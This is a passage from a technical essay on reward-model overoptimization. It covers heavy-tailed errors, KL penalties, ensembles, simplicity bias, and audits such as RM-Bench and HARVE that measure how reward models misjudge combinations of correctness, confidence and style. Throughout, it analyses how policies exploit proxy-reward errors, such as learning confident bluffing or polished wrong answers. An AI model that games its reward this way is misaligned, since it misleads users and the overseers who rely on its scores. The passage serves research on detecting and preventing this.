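Real judges are noisy as well as additive. When their additive scores rank two answers in the wrong order, averaging several judges makes the wrong choice more likely, because it reduces the noise but not the ranking error. Suppose each judge compares a confident wrong answer with a hedged wrong answer, which is the better of the two, and adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each additive score. The additive scores favor the confident answer by 0.1, so a single judge picks it 64% of the time. Averaging four such judges raises this to 76%, and averaging sixteen raises it to 92%.

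The usual checks on errors wouldn't catch this. Like random noise, the additive fit's errors average zero across the four equally common cells and show no linear trend against the score. But the combination of features fully determines each error, so an optimizer that favors one combination gets the same error every time.

### When independent error is enough

The calculation for the noisy judge relied on normal distributions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through other cases in which the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. They find that the outcome depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

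If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, selection helps only up to a threshold. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that however large the error already is, the expected excess stays the same. Past the threshold, a higher proxy therefore gives no further information about the goal.

A power-law error is worse because its extreme values are much more common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with a bounded goal, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top-scoring candidates. In their plot, the expected goal rises at first as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply and ends at the value it would have without any selection. They suggest that with such errors, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may not be safe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates. If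 the goal also has a power-law tail, and a thicker one than the error's, this problem disappears and the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top-scoring candidates.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the analysis to training with a KL penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail probability P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

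e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Suppose the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy whose mean proxy score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below ε. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its mean, no matter how high the proxy score is. This result doesn't require the error and the true value to be independent.

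The KL penalty fails because a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with less divergence by exploiting rarer, more extreme errors. Suppose the error exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average proxy reward by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000 gains the same 15 points at a divergence of about 0.0003.

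Kwa and colleagues also prove that the mean true value of the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided that the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the proxy has a continuous distribution.

They prove that when answers are selected for a proxy score above a threshold t, and the proxy's error is independent of the true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true value of the selected answers returns to the average before selection as t rises. This holds if the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

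The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy and the KL divergence would grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They also examined two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing that would give a policy a large score at a small divergence. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

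A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the theorem doesn't apply to a rubric reward clipped to lie between 0 and 1. But a reward model that misses an interaction can misdirect training even without heavy-tailed errors. In the four-cell table, the largest error is 0.25, and training still turns hedged wrong answers into confident ones.

Independence matters more in that setting, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero at every true value, but the expected true value still goes to 0 as we select for higher proxy scores. This is because an extreme score is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an extremely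 good answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but thicker tails where the true value is lower. Selecting for higher proxy scores then drives the expected true value to minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose proxy has a systematic error but no random noise. The proxy and the goal use the same formula for a user's satisfaction, but the proxy underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and goal scores have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score gets 986 on the goal, while the best goal score among the candidates is 56,539. They caution that their example is too simple to be compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

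### Experiments with a stronger reward model as the reference

Measuring over-optimization directly would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of humans. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

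The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data with n up to 1,000 before testing its predictions with n up to 60,000.

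Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more labels gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a small one but over-optimized about as much. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

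Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved noise can't produce a downturn. They interpret α as partly reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. They give the example of a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data where this is true, then applies it to answers that are already too long. Random labeling errors can't explain the fall, because their labels always preferred the answer that the gold model scored higher.

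This is still an interpretation of a curve, because the experiment did not identify which features the proxies got wrong. A power-law error with a bounded goal can also produce a rise followed by a fall, as can a noiseless additive score on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable prompts. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in these experiments depended on the true value, but they concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

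Gao and colleagues also estimate the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during optimization. If the constants stay the same in each round, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. Retraining reduces the extremal part of the loss but not the regressional part. The estimate depends on each new reward model being able to learn what the previous one missed. Retraining a score that is additive by design changes only its weights, so the score still can't represent interactions between features.

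### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model setup with open models and ensembles of five. The five shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

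They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection, the minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no over-optimization, with or without flipped labels. The mean over-optimized when labels were flipped. One likely reason is that all five reward models had learned from the same flipped labels, so their errors were not independent. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop over-optimization. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which markedly reduced performance.

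Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks tested.

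Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But some errors survived because every member made them. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

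Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need or make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs, including ensembles that share one network and differ only in their final layers. It also describes a comparison that found ensembles of small fine-tuned add-ons more effective than these shared-network ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that add-on ensembles and methods that average model weights still start from a single pretrained model, and so lack the variety that helped most in the group's experiments.

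Penalizing disagreement between ensemble members helps with a missing interaction only if their scores differ because of it. If all five members have learned that confidence is good on average, they give similar scores to confident wrong answers, and the penalty has no effect.

Taking the minimum has more potential, because the minimum of two sums need not be a sum. For example, if one judge's score is 0.4 + 0.6 · confident and another's is 2 · right − 0.4 · confident, the smaller score equals the true value in all four cells of the table. But the first score doesn't depend on correctness at all, and there is no reason to expect that training five models on the same comparisons would produce such a pair, so designers would have to build it deliberately.

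### Errors that help training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors do no harm and others speed up learning, whereas we have so far counted every departure from the true value as a defect. They study policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients.

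In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit, that sets its probability. During training, the logit of an answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

An answer becomes more probable only if its reward beats the current average, and the increase is proportional to how often the policy already gives that answer. A mediocre but common answer can therefore gain more probability than an excellent but rare one.

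Suppose a task has two requirements. The policy meets exactly one of them 60% of the time, both 1% of the time, and neither 39% of the time. For simplicity, treat each outcome as a single answer. If each requirement earns half a point, the average reward is 0.31. The half-complete answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114, and the complete answer's at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007. If only complete answers earn a point, the half-complete answer's logit shrinks at 0.006 and the complete answer's grows at 0.010.

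Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre answer too low a reward can then help, because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on that answer.

The idea was tested on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using prompts that each carried two formatting constraints. An additive reward gave half a point per constraint, and an all-or-nothing reward gave one point only when both were met. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the additive reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, the additive reward taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

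So an additive score is harmless at the ideal optimum when the complete answer is achievable and ranks first, but a real training run can stall long before it reaches that answer.

The same analysis shows when a missing interaction may do little damage. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, errors on answers with a very low starting probability hardly affect training. A policy that almost never bluffs at the start may therefore stay honest through a short run, even when the formula for the optimum predicts a large shift. This protection weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the starting probability has to be exponentially small in the length of training.

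Errors also differ in how much they matter for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the reference. A modified accuracy score that ignores misrankings that are probably harmless usually predicted how much the language models improved better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4.

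### Telling the two failures apart

A falling true value doesn't distinguish a missing interaction from noise, since heavy-tailed noise can cause it too. A more direct test is to write four versions of an answer to the same question (right and confident, right and hedged, wrong and confident, wrong and hedged) and compute

[r(right, confident) − r(right, hedged)] − [r(wrong, confident) − r(wrong, hedged)].

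This is 1.0 for the true values and 0 for any additive score. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result from one set of four has a standard error of 1.0, which is too large to tell the two cases apart. Averaging over 25 questions reduces the standard error to 0.2, which is small enough. The judge must be able to recognize the right answer to each question, or a factual mistake will look like a missing interaction. Re-running the same judge five times on one answer isn't a substitute, because it reveals only the error that changes between runs.

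The table compares a missing interaction with independent, light-tailed noise.

| | Independent noise | Missing interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Random slips in labels or verdicts | A score that leaves out a combination of features |
| More data | Reduces the error | Helps only if the model can represent the interaction and the data contain the telling combinations |
| More judges | Raise true value, from 1.25 to 1.58 in the best-of-16 example | Change nothing if they share the same additive score, and can expose a reversal that noise was hiding |
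| KL penalty | Limits a gain in true value | Slows the shift towards bluffing but leaves the odds ratio between confidence and correctness unchanged |
| Four-version test, averaged over many questions | Approaches the true interaction | Stays near zero |

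## Why trained reward models tend to miss interactions

A reward model that scores near zero on the four-version test is additive in correctness and confidence, but we can't tell why from the test. The designers may have written the reward as a sum. The training data may contain too few answers that show the interaction. Or the network may have learned the simple relations in the data but not yet the interaction.

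### Sums by construction

Rubric rewards are usually sums by design, and theorists often assume a sum too. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) note in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that earlier theory on learning from preferences typically assumes a reward that is linear in fixed, known features. Guarantees proved under this assumption don't account for an interaction unless the features already include the product of the interacting terms.

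A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't have to be additive in this way, because "right and confident" could be one of the internal features that its last layer adds up. If it is additive anyway, the cause is the data or the training.

### How much data an interaction takes

Suppose annotators score N answers, a quarter of them in each cell of the four-cell table, and scores within a cell have standard deviation s. A main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the data, so its variance is 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N. The interaction combines four averages, each over N/4 answers, so its variance is 4 · 4s²/N = 16s²/N. Taking square roots gives standard errors of 2s/√N for the main effect and 4s/√N for the interaction.

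If an interaction is half as large as a main effect and has twice the standard error, it is a quarter as large relative to that error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction equally well takes 16 times the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and explained it again in a 2023 post of the same name. In the 2018 post's example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect at the usual 5% level has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size.

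The factor of 16 depends on what "half as large" means. A statistics blog post, *Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019), points out that the disadvantage disappears if we code each feature as +1 or −1 and compare coefficients of equal size. Coded this way, with R for correctness and C for confidence, the four-cell table becomes

value = 0.25 + 0.45 · R + 0.05 · C + 0.25 · R · C,

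and all the coefficients have the same standard error. The interaction then takes about 3.2 times as much data as the main effect of correctness, and only a twenty-fifth as much as the main effect of confidence. So with balanced data, sample size is a poor excuse for missing this particular interaction.

A shortage of data better explains missed interactions that only weaken an effect than those that reverse it. According to the methods blog Data Colada, if a study needs 100 people to detect an effect, a study of whether a second factor shrinks that effect by 70% needs 800. By the same calculation, detecting the interaction in the confidence table, where the effect changes sign, takes only 144. Many rubric interactions only weaken an effect, such as the one between using evidence and factual grounding.

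### When 2% of answers are confident and wrong

Nothing guarantees that the four kinds of answer are equally common. In general, the variance of the interaction is

s² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄),

where each n is the number of answers in one cell. The smallest cell dominates this sum. Take 10,000 answers in the mix below.

| Answer | Share of answers | True value | Best additive fit to this mix |
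|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 60% | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Right and hedged | 20% | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Wrong and hedged | 18% | 0.0 | −0.09 |
| Wrong and confident | 2% | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The variance is 3.9 times what it would be with balanced data, and the 200 confident wrong answers account for 80% of it. Collecting 200 more confident wrong answers would reduce the variance as much as collecting about 6,700 more answers in the original proportions.

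When the score leaves out the interaction (last column), its weight on confidence rises from 0.1 in the balanced table to 0.49, because nearly every confident answer in the data is right. The score overrates confident wrong answers by 0.8. Yet it explains 91% of the variance in true value, up from 77% in the balanced case, so it looks like the better reward model by the usual measure. If a policy starts out confident in 10% of its wrong answers, the KL-penalized optimum for this score at β = 0.1 is confident on 94% of the prompts it cannot answer.

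Training on comparisons doesn't solve the problem. If we pair these answers at random, only 72 pairs in 10,000 contain a confident wrong answer and a hedged wrong one, and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer the hedged answer in about 43 of those 72. An additive score fitted to all the pairs gives confidence a weight of about 0.50 and correctly ranks 98.7% of the pairs whose true values differ.

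Still, 10,000 pairs of answers are enough to estimate the interaction if "right" and "confident" are specified as features in advance. With s = 1, the standard error of the interaction is 0.08, against a true value of 1.0. But the network isn't told which features matter. It is trained only to reduce the loss, and adding the interaction to the best additive score would lower the average loss from 0.655 to 0.652. Many other patterns in the data could lower it by as much, including some that appear in the sample only by chance.

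All of this assumes that annotators notice when an answer is wrong. If they don't, their choices contain no interaction for the network to learn, however many answers they see.

### Are interactions usually small?

An additive score may be good enough if interactions are mostly minor. The best evidence on this comes from engineering. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) analyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, which vary several factors together, on subjects including wet clutches and laser-printed paper. The aim was to quantify three regularities that experimenters already relied on: sparsity (few of the possible effects matter), hierarchy (main effects tend to be larger than interactions), and heredity (an interaction is more likely to matter when its factors also matter separately).

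Interactions tend to be smaller than main effects, a pattern called effect hierarchy. This limits how much an additive score loses on average, but it also means that the interactions that do exist take more data to estimate, as in Gelman's calculation.

Li also reports a fourth regularity, that most two-factor interactions distinguishable from noise are synergistic. When an engineer sets both factors to the level that raises the result, the interaction usually raises it further, and when both are at the level that lowers the result, the interaction usually counteracts the fall. The four-cell table and the two-part conjunction both have this form. In systems like these, an additive model correctly identifies the best combination but overrates the mixed ones, so it does harm mainly where the best combination can't be reached.

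It would be rash to conclude more than this from experiments on clutches. Engineers have often picked factors that they expect to act separately. A survey of manufacturing experiments also can't settle whether tone changes the worth of a medical claim, because that depends on readers.

### Networks fit simple relations first

Even with ample data, the order in which a network learns may matter. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. In several settings, researchers have observed that networks tend to fit simple relations before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias.

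Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so it has no interactions at all. Their measure is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

I(F; Y) is the information that the network's prediction F carries about the correct label Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information F adds once we know the linear classifier's prediction L. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network has learned nothing useful beyond what the linear classifier captures.

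They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and an artificial task whose labels combined a linear term with a wave. Each network first improved almost entirely by matching a linear classifier, and only then went beyond it. On one of the photograph tasks, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label when the two performed equally well, compared with 31% for a random classifier that was equally informative about the label. Later training didn't erase the linear part, even when the network came to fit every training example.

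Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that the finer structure of images made no difference to what a network learned early in training. They built imitations of CIFAR-10 that kept only some of its statistical structure. The simplest drew each class of images from a normal distribution with the same pixel averages and covariances as the real images in that class. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on this imitation did as well on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. With two more realistic imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

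A covariance describes how two inputs vary together, though, so pairs count as low-order. If confidence rises with correctness among good answers but falls as correctness rises among bad ones, the two groups differ in covariance. By this measure, a model would learn a two-feature interaction after the main effects but well before the patterns that took thousands of steps.

### Language data

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested the idea on transformers, the type of network behind language models, by training them to predict hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) from the visible ones. To control the complexity of the text, they first trained restricted transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. A network with n layers can capture interactions among up to 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so the limit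 is two tokens for one layer, three for two layers and five for three layers. Text sampled from such a network imitates the interactions in real text up to that limit.

They then trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and tested it on the imitations during training. For about 20 passes through the data, its errors on the different imitations were similar. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the low-order imitations but was still improving on the high-order ones.

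The stages are sharper in an artificial version of the experiment, where sequences had 20 tokens that interacted in groups of four. The error of a three-layer network stalled first at the level of the best two-token approximation, then at the level of the best three-token approximation, before falling to the level of the full pattern.

The order of an interaction includes the hidden token, so an order-two interaction links the hidden token to one visible token. A network limited to order two adds up a separate contribution from each visible token, which makes it additive in the terms used here. Joint effects of two visible tokens begin at order three. At the first plateau, the network therefore remains additive for a while before it learns these joint effects, and it would stay additive if training stopped there.

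### Staircases

Whether the later stages arrive at all can depend on the earlier ones. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 features, each coded as +1 or −1. One was a single product of ten features. The other was a staircase:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

The same network with the same settings learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the lone product, even though the staircase contains that product as its last term. The network's estimates show that it learned x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and so on, with each term making the next easier to learn. With the lone product, finding nine of the ten features gives the network no more correlation with the target than finding none.

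Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this into a nearly exact condition for wide two-layer networks. They write the target as a sum of products of ±1 features. If the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, the network can generally learn the target from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of candidate features. Otherwise, that many examples is not enough. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ meets the condition, but z₁z₂z₃ alone does not. A method that only reweights fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples for either target. The condition is not fully exact because some unusually symmetric targets meet it and still can't be learned this way.

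The four-cell table easily meets the staircase condition. Its ±1 formula contains R, C and R · C, and R alone would be enough of a step toward R · C. The staircase results therefore suggest that a network that has learned to recognize right answers should learn this interaction soon afterwards, so they don't explain why a reward model misses it.

A conjunction of ten requirements also passes, but with very small coefficients. With each requirement coded as ±1, "all ten hold" is the sum of a constant and 1,023 products, each with a coefficient of 1/1,024. The guarantee in the 2021 paper is weak here because it allows the number of examples to grow polynomially as the terms multiply and the coefficients shrink. Data is also scarce again, because if the ten features are independent and each is present half the time, only one answer in 1,024 meets all ten requirements.

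The citation problem is the one that trained reward models tend to miss. Suppose a claim and the paper it cites each concern one of the same two topics, and the answer is good only if the topics match. With the topics coded as ±1, the value is claim · paper. Neither topic predicts quality by itself, so the network has no simpler term to learn before the product. A product of two features is still much easier to learn this way than a product of ten, but a real mismatch between a claim and its source depends on far more than two details. In contrast, "cites a real paper" probably does have a main effect, which the network can learn straight away.

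### From pixels and tokens to tone

Applying these results to reward models is a large extrapolation, because the inputs in the experiments were pixels, tokens and ±1 variables, while correctness and confidence are properties of whole answers. Confidence is often visible in a few words, such as "I think" or "definitely". Correctness depends on combinations of many words and on facts outside the text, which makes it a very high-order function of the tokens. If simplicity bias carries over, a reward model should learn to detect tone early in training and correctness late. For part of its training, it would reward confidence on average because it couldn't yet tell right answers from wrong ones. This failure is different from recognizing both features well but combining them badly.

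The more serious objection is that reward models are pretrained. A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about people who were confident and wrong. If its internal state already has a direction for "confident and wrong", the last layer only needs to put a negative weight on it. The interaction is then as simple to learn as a main effect, and simplicity bias gives no reason to expect the model to miss it. But Refinetti and colleagues found the same ordering in image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a larger dataset. This is some evidence that the bias survives pretraining, though classifying images is very different from recognizing bluffing.

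All these experiments concern the order of learning, and the networks that trained for longer usually learned the complex relations too. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) argues that successful image networks must be finding high-order correlations, because the classes differ in them. Simplicity bias can therefore explain a missing interaction only if training stops before the network learns it, or if learning it would by then barely reduce the loss.

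*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models track single-word frequencies very early in training, then pairs, then triples. It suggests that the underlying preference may be for frequent patterns, which happen to be mostly simple. If that is right, much of what looks like simplicity bias in a reward model comes from the same data shortage, and a dataset with more confident wrong answers would fix both.

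Higuchi and colleagues analyze a reward network directly, in theory. In their model, an answer is a list of d independent, normally distributed features, and its true reward is σ(θ · x), a weighted sum of the features passed through a curve. This reward can contain interactions, since squaring "right + confident" gives a term that is twice their product. A two-layer network first has to find the direction θ and then fit the curve. The time it takes to find θ depends on the lowest order at which the reward, or some function of the reward, carries information about θ. That time grows in proportion to d at order one or two, and with d² at order three.

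Their training scheme weights each example by e^(y/β), where y is its noisy reward. This can expose a low-order signal that is hard to see in the raw reward, but if β is too small, a few misleading high-scoring examples dominate. The scheme would not help with matching claims to papers, because the value there can only be +1 or −1. Any function of that value is a constant plus a multiple of the same product, so no weighting can create a main effect to start from.

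Higuchi and colleagues also stress that a small average error on the starting policy's answers doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the factor e^(r/β) magnifies errors where the reward is high. The additive score in the 2% example has this problem, even though its mean squared error is only 0.016. But neither a model with a single hidden direction nor the experiments with photographs, Wikipedia text and staircases measure how trained reward models handle correctness and tone.

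Researchers could get that measurement by repeating the four-version test at intervals while training a reward model, once on the 2% mix and once on a balanced set of the same size. If scarce examples are to blame, the interaction should appear early in the balanced run and late or never in the 2% run. If simplicity bias is to blame, the interaction should lag behind the main effect of correctness in both runs. If the pretrained model already represents confident error, the interaction and the main effect should rise together in the balanced run from the first few hundred steps.

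## Tests of reward models and judges without any policy training

Anyone who can query a reward model can check how it handles combinations of features, without training a policy. The basic method is to edit one feature of an answer, keep the rest fixed, and record how the score changes.

The editing matters because good features tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French website where users compare chatbots, reports a correlation of 0.60 between how heavily a language model uses bold type, lists and headings and how highly voters rate it. Voters may like formatting, or stronger models may organize better answers more clearly, and the votes alone can't separate these explanations. According to the analysis, separating them would take an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content the same.

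### Crossing two edits

Editing one feature and averaging the change in score over right and wrong answers measures only that feature's main effect. Measuring an interaction requires varying two features and scoring all four combinations, as in the four-version test for correctness and confidence. If polish replaces confidence in that test, the result is the penalty for being wrong in polished answers minus the penalty in plain ones. Zero means polish adds the same amount to the scores of right and wrong answers, and a negative result means polish reduces the penalty for mistakes.

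*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports three of the four scores needed to measure how length and correctness interact in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a short correct answer, 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The mistake therefore lowered the short answer's score by 0.01, and the extra length raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19. The missing score is for a long correct answer, and the other three don't determine it. If the two effects simply added, it would be 4.48 + 0.19 = 4.67. If it were 4.80, the interaction would be 0.13, and the mistake would lower the long answer's score by 0.14. If it were 4.60, the interaction would be −0.07, and the long wrong answer would score higher than the long correct one.

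The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a plain wrong answer, 1 to a polished wrong one, 2 to a plain right one and 3 to a polished right one. These scores are additive. Converting them to probabilities with the σ function from the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the interaction becomes −0.16. An auditor should therefore measure the interaction in the quantity that training will optimize. A reversal, where polish raises the score of right answers and lowers the score of wrong ones, remains after any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores.

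### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, published in October 2024, varies correctness and style independently across about 1,300 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In chat, the researchers had it insert a factual error. In mathematics and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution. They produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

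Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives a three-by-three matrix of accuracies, which Liu, Yao and colleagues summarize in three numbers. Normal accuracy covers pairs in the same style. Easy accuracy covers pairs where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers pairs where the wrong answer does. Of the nearly 40 reward models they tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 56.1% on hard pairs.

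Style clearly has a large effect on these scores, but the three accuracies can't tell us whether it changes the penalty for being wrong. To see why, take two styles and write "margin" for the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's:

- easy margin − hard margin = twice the main effect of polish
- easy margin + hard margin = penalty for being wrong when polished + penalty when plain

The interaction is the difference between those two penalties, and neither line contains it. The four-cell confidence table makes a good test case, with confidence in the place of polish:

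| Comparison | Margin, true values | Margin, additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: right and confident against wrong and hedged | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hard: right and hedged against wrong and confident | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Normal: both confident | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Normal: both hedged | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The easy and hard margins are identical. The normal margins differ, but they average 0.9 in both columns, so averaging them removes the only trace of the interaction. Accuracy is even less informative, because both scores rank all four pairs correctly. The additive fit's only mistake is in how it ranks two wrong answers, and RM-Bench always compares a right answer with a wrong one.

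The benchmark can still be used for a crossed test, because Liu, Yao and colleagues released the answers. Anyone can score all six versions of each and compare how much being wrong lowers the score in each style. The result would mean little where the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which may be common. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, and its correctness scores for right and wrong answers were clearly different in safety but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

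High accuracy on hard pairs isn't always a good sign either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on them, by far the highest among the top 20 models, but only 57.5% on easy pairs. We would expect this pattern from a scorer with a mild preference for plain answers, since that preference helps on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the elaborate one, and hurts on easy pairs, where the right answer is.

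### HARVE and legal answers with one flaw

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that differ by one planted flaw. Of the 1,203 pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. For the 784, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add a flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions average only 1% more words, so length can't explain much of the result.

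Overall, the reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but the rates varied widely by flaw. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight models for five of the legal categories, each with about 70 test pairs.

| Flaw added to a good answer | Lowest rate of preferring the good answer | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses who bears the burden of proof | 87% | 100% |
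| Leaves out one element of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
| Adds citations that don't support the claim | 46% | 96% |
| Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51% | 99% |
| Removes appropriate hedges | 21% | 77% |

The missing element and the citations that don't support their claims are both failed conjunctions. The reward models detected both less reliably than a reversed burden of proof, which six of them detected every time. One of those six, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, had the worst result on hedges. In 79% of pairs, it did not give the higher score to the answer that kept the hedges.

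These results can't establish a missing interaction, because each pair contains only one edit. In the last category, every good answer needed its hedges. A reward model that had learned when hedges are appropriate would score 100%, and so would one that rewarded hedges everywhere. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need matching questions on which the law is settled, where a hedge only adds unnecessary doubt. Fein and colleagues' earlier test of hedging has the same limitation, because it added hedges only to wrong answers.

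Liu, Bo and colleagues also looked inside the reward models. The last layer of each one computes the score as r = w · h, where h is the final internal state and w holds the layer's weights. For each kind of flaw that often fooled a reward model, they averaged the change in h from the good answer to the flawed one, using only the pairs it got wrong. This gave one direction per flaw. They then edited the weights:

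new w = w − α · P w,

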